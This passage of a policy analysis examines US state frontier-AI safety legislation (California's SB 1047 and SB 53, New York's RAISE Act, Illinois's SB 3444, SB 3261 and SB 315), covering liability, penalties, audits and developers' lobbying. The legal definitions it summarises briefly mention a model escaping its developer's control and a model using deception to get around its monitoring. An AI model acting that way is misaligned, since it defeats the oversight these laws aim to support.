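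Responsibility shifted to someone who modified a model only when the changes were very large. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model.

The bill's definition of a derivative was poorly drafted. Read literally, it includes a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would leave out a version that a stranger had modified for less. Legislators almost certainly meant to include cheap changes, and both sides read the bill that way, but a developer's lawyers would have noticed the literal meaning.

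### What a violation would have cost

Only the attorney general could sue under the bill, except that employees could ask a court to stop violations of the whistleblower rules. A court could impose the main penalty only if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For a first violation, the penalty was capped at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and for any later one, at 30%. If that computing power cost $100 million, the caps would have been $10 million and $30 million. Under Minnesota's law, a company could face the same maximum penalties for 20 and 60 nudified images.

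These penalties were small compared with the harms the bill was meant to prevent. Suppose a $2 million safeguard would remove a 1% chance of a $500 million disaster. Omitting it would be negligent under Learned Hand's formula, because it would prevent $5 million in expected harm. But if the developer risked only the $10 million penalty, the safeguard would save it just $100,000 in expected penalties, so going without would be cheaper.

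The attorney general could also recover damages, punitive damages and legal fees, which were the larger threat. A developer that expected to pay for the whole $500 million loss would install the safeguard. Victims couldn't sue under the bill, but it preserved their rights under other laws.

A developer that skipped its annual audit without endangering anyone would have faced no penalty, but the attorney general could have asked a court to order it to comply.

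### What the August amendments changed

The bill was originally much stricter. The March 2024 version, described by the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024), required a developer to decide before training whether it could rule out dangerous abilities, and to certify its answer under penalty of perjury to a new state body, the Frontier Model Division. It also let the attorney general seek deletion of a model. It had no $100 million threshold, and it capped penalties at percentages of all development costs except labour, which would usually exceed the cost of computing alone.

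Legislators had softened some of this by July 23, when Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly's appropriations committee that it still couldn't support the bill. It mainly objected that the state would judge the content of safety plans before any harm had occurred, when nobody yet knew which practices worked. Anthropic said that when it first applied its own safety policy to a product launch, it found many ambiguities, even though its chief executive had spent months helping to draft the policy. It proposed that companies write and publish their own plans, and share liability for any catastrophe that an inadequate plan helped cause.

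Wiener amended the bill on August 15. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reports that he replaced "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with "reasonable care", removed the perjury penalty and abolished the Frontier Model Division. The change of standard probably mattered most, because a developer can show what precautions it took more easily than it can show that a new kind of model is safe.

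Anthropic got roughly half of what it had asked for.

| Anthropic's request in July | The final bill |
|---|---|
| Before harm, enforce only against missing plans, false statements or imminent danger | Limited the main penalties to harm or imminent danger, but allowed court orders over any violation |
| Count the quality of a company's plan when judging reasonable care | Did so |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Did so, but gave some of its powers to another agency and created a new board |
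| Drop rules on the pricing of computing and AI models | Did so |
| Drop identity checks on cloud customers | Kept them |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents | Kept the 72-hour deadline |
| Narrow the whistleblower protections | Kept them broad |

On August 21, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it wasn't certain. It called the burden feasible for companies like itself, but worried that the audit rules were ambiguous and that the attorney general could seek court orders before any harm had happened. It did not ask Newsom to sign the bill.

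Anthropic's beliefs about the danger can't have changed much in 29 days, so this is good evidence that the size of the burden affects a company's position. But Anthropic had asked the legislature to keep developers' liability for catastrophes, the part other opponents most wanted to remove. A company interested only in lowering its own costs wouldn't have done that. Anthropic may also have seen an advantage in the bill, since it already had a safety policy and pointed out that some competitors didn't.

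Few others changed their position. On the day of the amendments, eight of California's Democrats in the U.S. House asked Newsom to veto the bill. Four days later, in a letter, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged improvements but still saw "substantial problems". In the Los Angeles Times article *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024), Russell Wald of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI called the changes "more about optics than substance". Gary Marcus, a scientist and prominent critic of the industry, complained to KQED that the bill had become mostly symbolic.

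### The case for punishing the user

The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) led the business opposition. In April 2024 it argued that liability "should rest with the user who intended to do harm" and not fall automatically on a developer who couldn't foresee every use. It said the law should regulate high-risk applications of AI, not the technology itself. NetChoice and other organisations (2024) likewise complained to Newsom that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse". They added that the legislature was already advancing bills that would hold bad actors directly responsible.

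CalChamber (2024) made the argument in most detail in a September letter, signed by 13 other groups, that asked for a veto. It pointed out that someone might fine-tune a model on weapons data that its developer had never used, perhaps years after release. It compared the developer to a maker of powerful engines, arguing that nobody would expect the company to guarantee that its engines would never end up in a dangerous car, or hold it liable for a crash when the engine had worked properly.

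Opponents also argued that developers couldn't know what the bill required. Two trade groups, SIIA and CTA (2024), wrote that no standards existed for measuring the risk that someone would misuse a frontier model. If so, a careful developer might still lose in court, and the safest response would be to stop publishing large models for download. Start-ups and university researchers, who build on those models because they can't afford to train their own, would then bear part of the burden.

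CalChamber added that a threshold based on computing power and cost would cover harmless large models and miss dangerous small ones.

### The replies

Holding the user responsible would do little to prevent the disasters SB 1047 targeted. Someone who releases a virus to kill thousands of people already faces the most severe legal punishments and couldn't pay for the damage. If the law holds only that person responsible, the companies that could have refused to help have no legal reason to spend money on preventing that help.

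Anthropic answered the engine comparison with a laptop. It argued that courts rightly don't blame a laptop's maker when a terrorist uses it to plan an attack, because the maker couldn't realistically have prevented the attack, whereas an AI developer can train its model not to help. This argument is much like Calabresi's idea of the cheapest cost avoider, and it works well for a model that the company runs on its own servers. The engine comparison fits a downloadable model better, since users can remove its safeguards, although the developer still decides whether to publish it.

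Supporters also said that the duty of care was nothing new. California's Civil Code already makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, and the supporters' summary argued that SB 1047 only made this clearer. CalChamber also cited existing law, which it said already holds bad actors accountable. The two sides disagreed about what a developer owes a victim when someone else commits the crime. Courts sometimes decide that a deliberate crime by someone else ends an earlier party's responsibility, and SB 1047 would have made it harder for developers to rely on that defence. The standard was an old one, as supporters said, but the bill would probably have increased developers' liability in practice.

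Several of the opponents' claims about the bill were wrong or exaggerated:

- CalChamber wrote that the bill demanded guarantees and imposed liability "regardless of culpability". The central duty was reasonable care, which a developer can meet even if harm follows. The separate ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk didn't mention care, however, so a developer that had missed such a risk might have broken it.
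- CalChamber also said that "critical harms" included automated phishing campaigns. A phishing campaign would have counted only if it did damage comparable to mass casualties or a $500 million attack on infrastructure.
- The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, said that developers would have to be able to shut down all derivative models, which is impossible once people have downloaded them. The final bill required this only for copies under the developer's control.

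CalChamber's best question still matters after these corrections. It asked whether releasing a model could ever be reasonable if the developer couldn't rule out a catastrophe. Reasonable care doesn't require ruling it out, but it can still require costly precautions when the possible loss is enormous. If a precaution would remove a 0.1% chance of a $100 billion pandemic, Hand's formula justifies spending up to $100 million on it, as much as training the model. Nobody could have confidently said whether the probability was 0.1% or a thousandth of that, so a developer would have had to guess, and a jury would have judged the guess after a disaster.

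### Who fought it and who backed it

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener on August 21, after the amendments. It argued that weapons risks are a matter of national security, which federal agencies are better equipped to handle, and that the bill might drive engineers and companies out of California. Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This is nearly right, because OpenAI mentioned the safety protocols, the attorney general's role and the new board only to say that the federal government should handle such matters.

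OpenAI's examples weaken its argument for federal regulation. The three bills in Congress that it listed as having its support would have backed the federal AI Safety Institute, widened access to research computing and funded AI education. As OpenAI described them, none would have required a developer to test a model or pay for harm. It also wrote that states could usefully legislate on deepfakes, and that summer it supported AB 3211, a California bill on labelling AI-generated content. That bill would also have applied to OpenAI, but would have cost it much less. These positions are consistent with both a sincere belief in federal control of national security and a wish to avoid liability.

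Meta had more to lose than OpenAI because it publishes its Llama models for anyone to download, so it couldn't monitor or withdraw them later. In June it complained that the bill set "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and required developers to meet standards that didn't exist, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Government Technology quotes Meta's objection to "disproportionate obligations on model developers", who might be held responsible for what others did with their technology. Meta's state policy manager, Kevin McKinley, said in August that the company shared Wiener's goals but that the bill was "really hard" to fix.

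Google told legislators that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", as The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reports. Google and OpenAI had already adopted safety frameworks that Anthropic described as similar to the bill's protocols, so existing compliance doesn't explain their positions well. The bill would have added outside audits, a state enforcer and liability if a developer's safety work turned out to be poor.

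Elon Musk was the main exception. On August 26 he wrote on X that it was a "tough call" but that California should probably pass the bill, and that he had argued for regulating AI for over 20 years. The bill would probably have covered his company xAI, which was training large models. Musk may simply have believed in the bill, but he was also suing OpenAI at the time, and xAI was trying to catch up with larger rivals that the bill would also have covered.

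xAI's later suit against Minnesota looks inconsistent with this, but the two laws would have cost it money in very different circumstances. SB 1047 threatened large payments only after a disaster, or the imminent threat of one, that xAI may have thought unlikely, and careful precautions would have been a defence. HF 1606 has no such defence, and its penalties apply to something Grok had done thousands of times.

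The objections fall into three groups, and some opponents raised more than one.

| Objection | Who raised it |
|---|---|
| Cost, or duties that developers couldn't realistically meet | Meta, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic (before the amendments), CalChamber, SIIA and CTA |
| The risk is unreal or distant | NetChoice and its co-signers, Chamber of Progress, CalChamber |
| Only the federal government should act | OpenAI, U.S. Chamber of Commerce, CalChamber |

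The large developers didn't publicly deny the danger, and OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all said they shared the bill's aims. Trade groups were less careful. The Chamber of Progress's *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition* accused legislators of acting on "science fiction fantasies". NetChoice and its co-signers called the harms "theoretical", citing research that language models can't learn new skills independently. That finding is irrelevant, because a model that learns nothing after release can still explain to someone how to make a weapon.

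Several of these groups supported the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which mostly binds other people. TechNet signed CalChamber's letter, and SIIA and the U.S. Chamber wrote their own. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's letter to Newsom (2024) called the bill premature and said it would duplicate federal efforts, which is at least consistent with supporting a federal deepfake law. SIIA's objection to placing the onus on "well-intentioned developers" fits the burden explanation more directly.

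### The veto

Industry representatives lobbied Newsom heavily during the month he had to decide. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also criticised it for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and therefore applying strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model. He wanted regulation to be based on evidence about how AI's abilities were developing.

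He wrote that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he disagreed with opponents who said there was no problem to solve or that the state had no role in national security risks.

Newsom's reasons don't fit together very well. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, the natural remedy is a bill that covers more developers, which CalChamber would have liked even less. His complaint about basic functions assumes that a model's dangers depend on where someone installs it. But the same general-purpose model can write a recipe in one conversation and help with a virus in the next, and its developer can't know during training which it will be used for. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who had closely followed the bill, argues in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that restrictions on use are unenforceable once companies have developed a system unsafely.

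Newsom's message contrasted SB 1047 with other bills the legislature had sent him about "current, rapidly evolving risks", including deepfakes. He had signed over a dozen AI bills in the previous 30 days. They included AB 2655, the removal law that X later defeated in court; its companion AB 2839, which covered people who distribute election deepfakes; and two laws protecting performers from digital copies of themselves. SB 926 made it a crime to create and share realistic sexual deepfakes that cause serious distress, and SB 981 required social media companies to let victims report them.

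These laws mostly bind the people who make and share deepfakes and the platforms that host them. SB 942, which Newsom also signed that month, binds the makers of AI tools, but it requires large ones to provide a free detection tool and put marks in the content they generate, not to run safety tests or pay damages. Newsom said he based his choices on how immediate each risk was. Sorting the bills by how much they would have cost AI developers gives almost the same result, so his decisions alone don't show which consideration mattered more to him.

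On the day of the veto, Newsom also appointed a group of experts, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to recommend workable rules for frontier models. The group's work informed SB 53, the narrower bill that Wiener introduced the following year.

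## California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act: disclosure in place of liability

On September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, Senator Wiener's second attempt to regulate frontier models. In December, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Both laws concern the same kinds of disaster as SB 1047, such as AI-assisted weapons and large cyberattacks, but they place a much lighter burden on developers. They make developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but they don't require reasonable care or give victims a new way to claim compensation. If a company fought SB 1047 and accepted these laws, the lighter burden probably explains the change, unless something else had changed too.

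### What developers have to do

SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. New York copied much of California's text, so the main duties are nearly identical. According to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act, a large developer has to:

- Publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework explains how the company tests for dangerous abilities, how it reduces the risks it finds, how it protects its model weights and how it uses outside evaluators. A company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.
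- Publish a report with each new model that summarises its risk assessments. The company can put this in the system card, the document that developers usually release with a model.
- Send the state a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from using its own models internally.
- Report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. If an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority.

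A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

The incident reports will miss some alarming events. In New York, the theft of a model's weights counts as an incident only if it results in death or injury, so a developer would probably have nothing to report if foreign spies copied a frontier model and nobody had yet been harmed. Developers must report one kind of incident even if nobody is injured, which is when a model uses deception to get around its monitoring, outside a test, in a way that shows the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

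Of the two laws, only California's protects whistleblowers. A developer can't stop employees who work on catastrophic risks from telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a catastrophic danger, or punish them for doing so. New York's general whistleblower law may still protect some people who report dangers to public safety.

### Who has to do it

Both laws apply to developers that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, the same computing threshold as in SB 1047. The heavier duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Smaller developers above the computing threshold must still report incidents and publish a short report with each model, but the main penalties in both laws apply only to large developers.

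When legislators were debating the threshold, only one existing model, xAI's Grok 3, was likely to exceed it, according to estimates from the research group Epoch cited in *RTFB the RAISE Act* (Mowshowitz, 2025). A rich company that trained a dangerous model with less computing power than the threshold would fall outside both laws.

### What a duty of care would add

Suppose two companies release equally dangerous models. The first promised in its framework to have outside biologists test every model, but it skips the tests to meet a launch date. The second promised only an internal review and carries it out. Only the first company has broken the law, even though neither model had outside testing. Under SB 1047, a court could have asked whether either company's precautions were reasonable.

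This gives companies a reason to promise less. A framework has to cover a list of topics, including testing, but no official decides whether the tests are good enough. A company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification. The main restraint is that journalists, researchers and rivals can read the document and criticize it.

New York's legislature had passed something much closer to SB 1047. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version that both chambers approved in June, required "appropriate safeguards" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also banned the release of a model that would create such a risk. It partly answered the complaint that developers would pay for other people's crimes, because harm caused by someone else counted only if:

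- the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it;
- the other person's conduct was a foreseeable result of those activities; and
- the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

The rewritten law dropped the safeguards duty, the ban, and a clause that let the attorney general ask a court to order a developer to comply.

### How much a violation costs

Only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties under either law. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The heavier duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue, and $1 million is 0.2% of that. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, it is 0.005%. SB 1047's maximum for a first violation would have been at least $10 million, plus damages.

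Suppose a company has promised a week of testing, and releasing its model a week early would bring in an extra $3 million. The company would still profit from skipping the tests even if the attorney general were certain to find out and win the maximum penalty of $1 million. If the chance of that were one in four, the expected penalty would be $250,000.

A violation could cost a company much more, though. The company might commit several violations at once by breaking its framework, publishing an incomplete report and misleading the public about both. New York's law also preserves victims' rights under other laws, so a victim suing for negligence could show the jury that the developer had ignored its own published safety plan. A large damages award would cost the developer far more than the fine. But a vaguer plan would make it harder for the victim to show that the developer had ignored it.

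### What California dropped

In June 2025, the expert group that Newsom appointed after his veto recommended that developers disclose more about their safety work and called outside assessment of that work essential. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on July 16, describes amendments that followed this advice. From 2030, large developers would have had to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they had followed their safety plan and whether the plan was clear enough to judge that. The auditor would have sent a summary to the attorney general. The committee compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams, and chose 2030 because few qualified auditors existed.

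The version that legislators amended on September 5 had no audit duty. The committee's July analysis also set out tougher rules on several other points:

| | Committee version, July 2025 | Final version, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Highest penalty | $10 million, for a repeated, knowing violation that created a serious danger | $1 million |
| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable if it results in death or injury |
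| Risk assessments of internal use | Public | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who work on these risks |
| Revenue at which the main duties begin | $100 million | $500 million |

The final law lowered the overall maximum penalty but raised the limit for some violations. Under the July version of the bill, a company that broke the law without endangering anyone risked at most $100,000 if it did so knowingly and $10,000 if it did so unknowingly, with 30 days to fix a first unknowing violation. The final law allows up to $1 million in either case, depending on the severity of the violation.

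Three changes match requests that CalChamber and other trade groups made in a letter that the July analysis reproduces: removing contractors from the definition of employee, stopping the attorney general from redefining which companies the law covered, and letting companies use existing model documents as their reports. The groups didn't get the 60-day period to fix violations or the more flexible deadline for reporting incidents that they also wanted. The letter responds to an earlier draft and doesn't mention the audits, so it isn't evidence of who had them removed.

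### Whether New York requires audits

Accounts of the RAISE Act disagree about audits. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* lists them among developers' obligations, and the Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* describes a mandatory independent review. The California committee called audits arguably the most significant difference between New York's bill and SB 53.

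The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required a yearly independent audit when Assembly member Alex Bores introduced it in March. The version that passed in June did not require one, and neither does the law as amended. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) also traces the removal to an earlier amendment.

| New York's bill | Yearly audit | Duty to install safeguards | Whistleblower protection | Maximum penalty, first and later violations |
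|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced, March 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5% and 15% of the computing cost of the developer's frontier models |
| Passed, June 2025 | No | Yes | No | $10 million and $30 million |
| Amended, March 2026 | No | No | No | $1 million and $3 million |

The California committee's footnote links to an earlier print of New York's bill, which probably explains its mistake. The committee cited New York's audit requirement as a reason to add audits to SB 53, although that requirement was no longer in New York's bill. California's legislators added the audits partly for that reason and later removed them.

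The change from percentages to fixed penalties in June 2025 helped the biggest spenders most. A developer that had spent $200 million on computing faced the same maximum before and after the change. For one that had spent $1 billion, the maximum for a first violation fell from $50 million to $10 million, and then to $1 million under the final amendments.

Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, on the condition that legislators amend it to be closer to California's law, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that she signed those amendments on March 27, 2026. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry and notes that the sponsors had wanted stronger rules.

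New York kept a few burdens that California doesn't impose. Besides the 72-hour deadline, large developers must register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, name their major owners and pay a share of the office's running costs. The office can also write rules and may consider requiring companies to report or publish more.

Outside evaluation remains voluntary. A developer has to describe how it uses outside evaluators, but *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* argues that this requirement leaves almost everything to the company's discretion. In May 2026 the RAISE Act's Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, introduced *S. 10373* (2026), which would require large developers to hire someone every year to verify that they had followed their frameworks. An Assembly version, *A. 11636* (2026), followed in July. Illinois also took up yearly audits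 in 2026.

### Who backed and fought them

Advocacy groups including Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53, and Common Sense Media, the University of California and several unions supported it. In July 2025, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it. CalChamber, TechNet, the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the Insights Association opposed it unless amended.

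Legislators then made the bill less burdensome, but most of these groups still opposed it. The Senate's list of opponents on September 9 included CalChamber, TechNet, CCIA, the software trade group BSA and the Consumer Technology Association. The Chamber of Progress was no longer on the list. TechNet and BSA had both backed the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

No frontier developer appears on the Senate's lists, but some took positions elsewhere.

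| Developer | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opposed, then mildly favourable after amendments | Endorsed before the final votes | Criticised the June version, welcomed the signing |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Asked for one national standard, then welcomed the signing | Welcomed the signing |
| Meta | Opposed | Called it a positive step after the signing | None known |
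| Google | Opposed | None known | None known |

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, three days after the amendments. That endorsement is the best evidence in the table because the bill could still have failed. OpenAI and Meta praised it only once it was law, when opposing it would have achieved nothing. In August, OpenAI had written to Newsom asking California to treat companies as compliant if they had signed up to equivalent European or federal commitments. The same month, Meta started a political committee in California to support candidates friendly to the AI industry. CCIA, a trade group that includes Google and Meta, opposed the bill while the two companies said little about it.

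According to Mowshowitz, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz circulated a memo against New York's RAISE Act and reportedly called legislators. The Assembly still passed the bill 119 to 22, and the Senate passed it 58 to 1. The Chamber of Progress called it "an eviction notice for New York's 9,000 AI startups". Mowshowitz replied that none of them would have had to do anything, because the bill covered only companies that had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models.

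Anthropic took no formal position on the June version. Its co-founder Jack Clark complained that the bill was too broad and that its fines put smaller companies at risk. Hochul's amendments cut those fines by 90 percent. When she signed the law, Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed it and called for a federal one.

Investors spent heavily to defeat the RAISE Act. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a network of political committees with more than $100 million. In November, while Hochul was still considering the bill, the group chose Bores, who was running for Congress, as its first target. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, the sponsors' account, says "tech lobbyists and venture capitalists" spent millions to kill or weaken the bill.

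The claim that opposition follows the burden doesn't explain Andreessen Horowitz's opposition well. The firm doesn't train frontier models, so the RAISE Act would not have burdened it directly. It owns stakes in companies that do, including OpenAI and xAI, but OpenAI accepted the law. The firm may have feared that other states would copy New York and later lower the thresholds until the rules reached its start-ups. It may also simply dislike AI regulation.

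### Why the developers changed their minds

All four large developers opposed SB 1047 at some point, and none is known to have formally opposed SB 53 in its own name. The burden explanation predicts this change, but there are at least three other possible reasons for it.

One explanation is that the developers had come to take the danger more seriously. The California committee quotes OpenAI's statement in April 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. It also quotes Google's warning that later versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro might significantly help with serious cyberattacks. But a company that had become more worried should have become more willing to accept strict rules as well as light ones. Clark's complaints about the June version of the RAISE Act, two months after OpenAI's statement, suggest that even Anthropic still cared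 a lot about the details. Anthropic had also warned most about the danger in 2024, so new evidence could change its views less.

Developers may also have backed the laws because they already did most of what the laws require. New York's legislature wrote in its findings that the major developers already published frameworks, and supporters of SB 53 called its demands "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". This probably made the laws easy to accept, but Google and OpenAI already had safety frameworks when they opposed SB 1047, which would have required much more of them. Existing compliance is therefore mostly a reason the burden was light, not a separate explanation for their support.

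Anthropic also had reason to like SB 53 because it resembled the company's own proposals, and a company is more likely to support such a bill whatever it costs. SB 53 lets companies write their own safety plans, as Anthropic had proposed in 2024, but leaves out the shared liability for catastrophes that Anthropic had also proposed. In July 2025 Anthropic published its own proposal for a transparency law, and the California committee noted that Anthropic had recently mentioned the bill's $100 million revenue threshold.

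Finally, developers may have accepted state laws as drafts of a federal one. Both laws let the state accept an equivalent federal standard for reporting incidents, and by copying California, New York reduced the number of different rules companies had to follow. This explanation fits OpenAI especially well, because it asked for federal rules in both years. But OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which Congress could also have copied. If developers were willing to see SB 53 become a national model, it was probably in part because the law required so little of them.

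## Three Illinois bills of 2026: a liability shield, liability for harm to children, and yearly audits

California and New York passed disclosure laws that left developers' liability for a catastrophe mostly unchanged. In the spring of 2026, Illinois legislators considered three bills about the same kinds of catastrophe, each of which placed the burden differently. SB 3444 would have protected developers from most lawsuits after a catastrophe. SB 3261 would have required safety plans from frontier developers and the companies behind popular chatbots. SB 315, which became law, follows the California and New York model and adds a yearly outside audit.

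OpenAI and Anthropic both took positions on these bills between early April and mid-May. Their views of the danger can't have changed much in five weeks, so any change in what they supported probably had another cause.

### SB 3444: a shield against lawsuits

Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444 on February 4, according to PPC Land (2026). The bill's text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would have excused a developer from liability for a "critical harm" that its model caused or materially enabled, provided that the developer:

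- did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly;
- had published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model; and
- had published a transparency report at release, with a summary of its risk assessments.

A critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm also had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. If someone used a model to make a chemical weapon that injured 30 people and did little other damage, the shield would not have covered the developer. It also seems not to have covered a cyberattack that a human hacker directed with a model's help, however much damage the attack did.

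The protection therefore applied only to very large harms. People injured by a weapon could sue the developer for negligence if there were 99 of them, but not if there were 100.

Victims would usually try to prove only negligence, not recklessness, which roughly means knowingly ignoring a serious risk. The shield would also have blocked strict liability, which courts sometimes impose on unusually dangerous activities. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) that a company's state of mind typically doesn't matter in strict liability cases and that the bill was "setting the bar very low".

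The conditions were easy to meet. The protocol needed only a "high-level summary" of the developer's tests, risk thresholds and precautions, and nobody would have checked whether these were adequate. A developer could skip both documents if it didn't reasonably foresee that the new model would be materially more capable or dangerous than one it had already evaluated. Complying with another state's similar rules would also have counted, so a company that already followed California's SB 53 would probably have gained the shield without writing anything new.

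The bill defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations or more than $100 million of computing to train, whereas SB 1047 had required both. This wider definition would have protected more companies from liability, although widening a definition normally burdens more of them.

One argument for this bargain is that a developer would lose the shield if it ignored its own protocol before release, which would give it a reason to keep its promises. The developer would also know in advance what it had to do, instead of waiting for a jury to judge its precautions after a disaster. But the developer would write those promises itself, and the bargain protects the public only if they are worth keeping. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has worked on bills to increase developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get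 almost complete protection in return for very little.

### SB 3261: safety plans and chatbots that children use

SB 3261, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, covered large frontier developers and large chatbot providers. Large frontier developers were those above the usual computing threshold with at least $500 million in revenue. Large chatbot providers were those with at least $25 million in revenue and a chatbot that had at least a million monthly users and was likely to attract minors. Both would have had to publish and follow a safety plan and report safety incidents to the attorney general within 15 days.

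SB 3261 used severe emotional distress, injury or death of a child to define a "child safety risk", which providers would have had to assess and plan for. Munis reported that the bill would make developers liable if a model caused these harms, but the text contains no such rule. If a teenager had died after a chatbot encouraged him to hurt himself, a provider that had followed its published plan and reported the death on time would have owed no penalty under the bill. A provider that hid the death could have owed up to $50,000, or perhaps $1 million if it was also a large frontier developer. His parents could have sued under ordinary law in either case, but the bill would have given them no new claim.

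The definition of a child safety risk also seems to contain a mistake. It covers only a frontier developer's model in a chatbot that the same developer operates. Read literally, it leaves out companies that build companion chatbots on someone else's model. But the $25 million threshold makes little sense unless legislators wanted to include those companies.

SB 3261 was stricter on catastrophic risk than the laws in California and New York. A developer's plan had to be good enough to prevent unreasonable catastrophic risk if carried out successfully. The developer also had to install appropriate safeguards and could not use or release a model that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk. New York's legislature had passed similar requirements in June 2025 and later removed them.

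Finally, an outside auditor would have assessed each large frontier developer every year and reported any breach of the plan and any passage too unclear to check. That would have discouraged companies from protecting themselves with vague promises.

### SB 315: disclosure with an audit

On May 11, Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed an amendment that replaced the text of an existing bill, SB 315, with a frontier AI law. The newsletter Transformer, quoted in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026), described it as a new version of SB 3261. The amendment left out the earlier bill's rules on children and its ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. It has the same title as a different bill from February (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3312*, 2026).

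The final statute, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Like California's law, it sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). From that date, large developers must file a yearly statement naming their main owners and pay a share of the state's costs. The Act sets no later start date for developers' duty to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. The duties to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor begin on January 1, 2028.

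Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, note that Illinois is the first state to require these audits. Each one works as follows:

1. The developer hires an outside firm. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.
2. The auditor sees whatever it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. The developer can make it read them on site and forbid it to take notes.
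3. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the auditor checks whether companies have complied with their own standards. A developer that promises little and keeps those promises should therefore pass. Unlike SB 3261, the statute does not require the auditor to list unclear promises.

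The state may never see an unredacted report. The May 11 version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) let developers withhold only what federal law required them to withhold. The final Act also lets them remove trade secrets and details that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. SB 3261 would have let the attorney general read the unredacted report.

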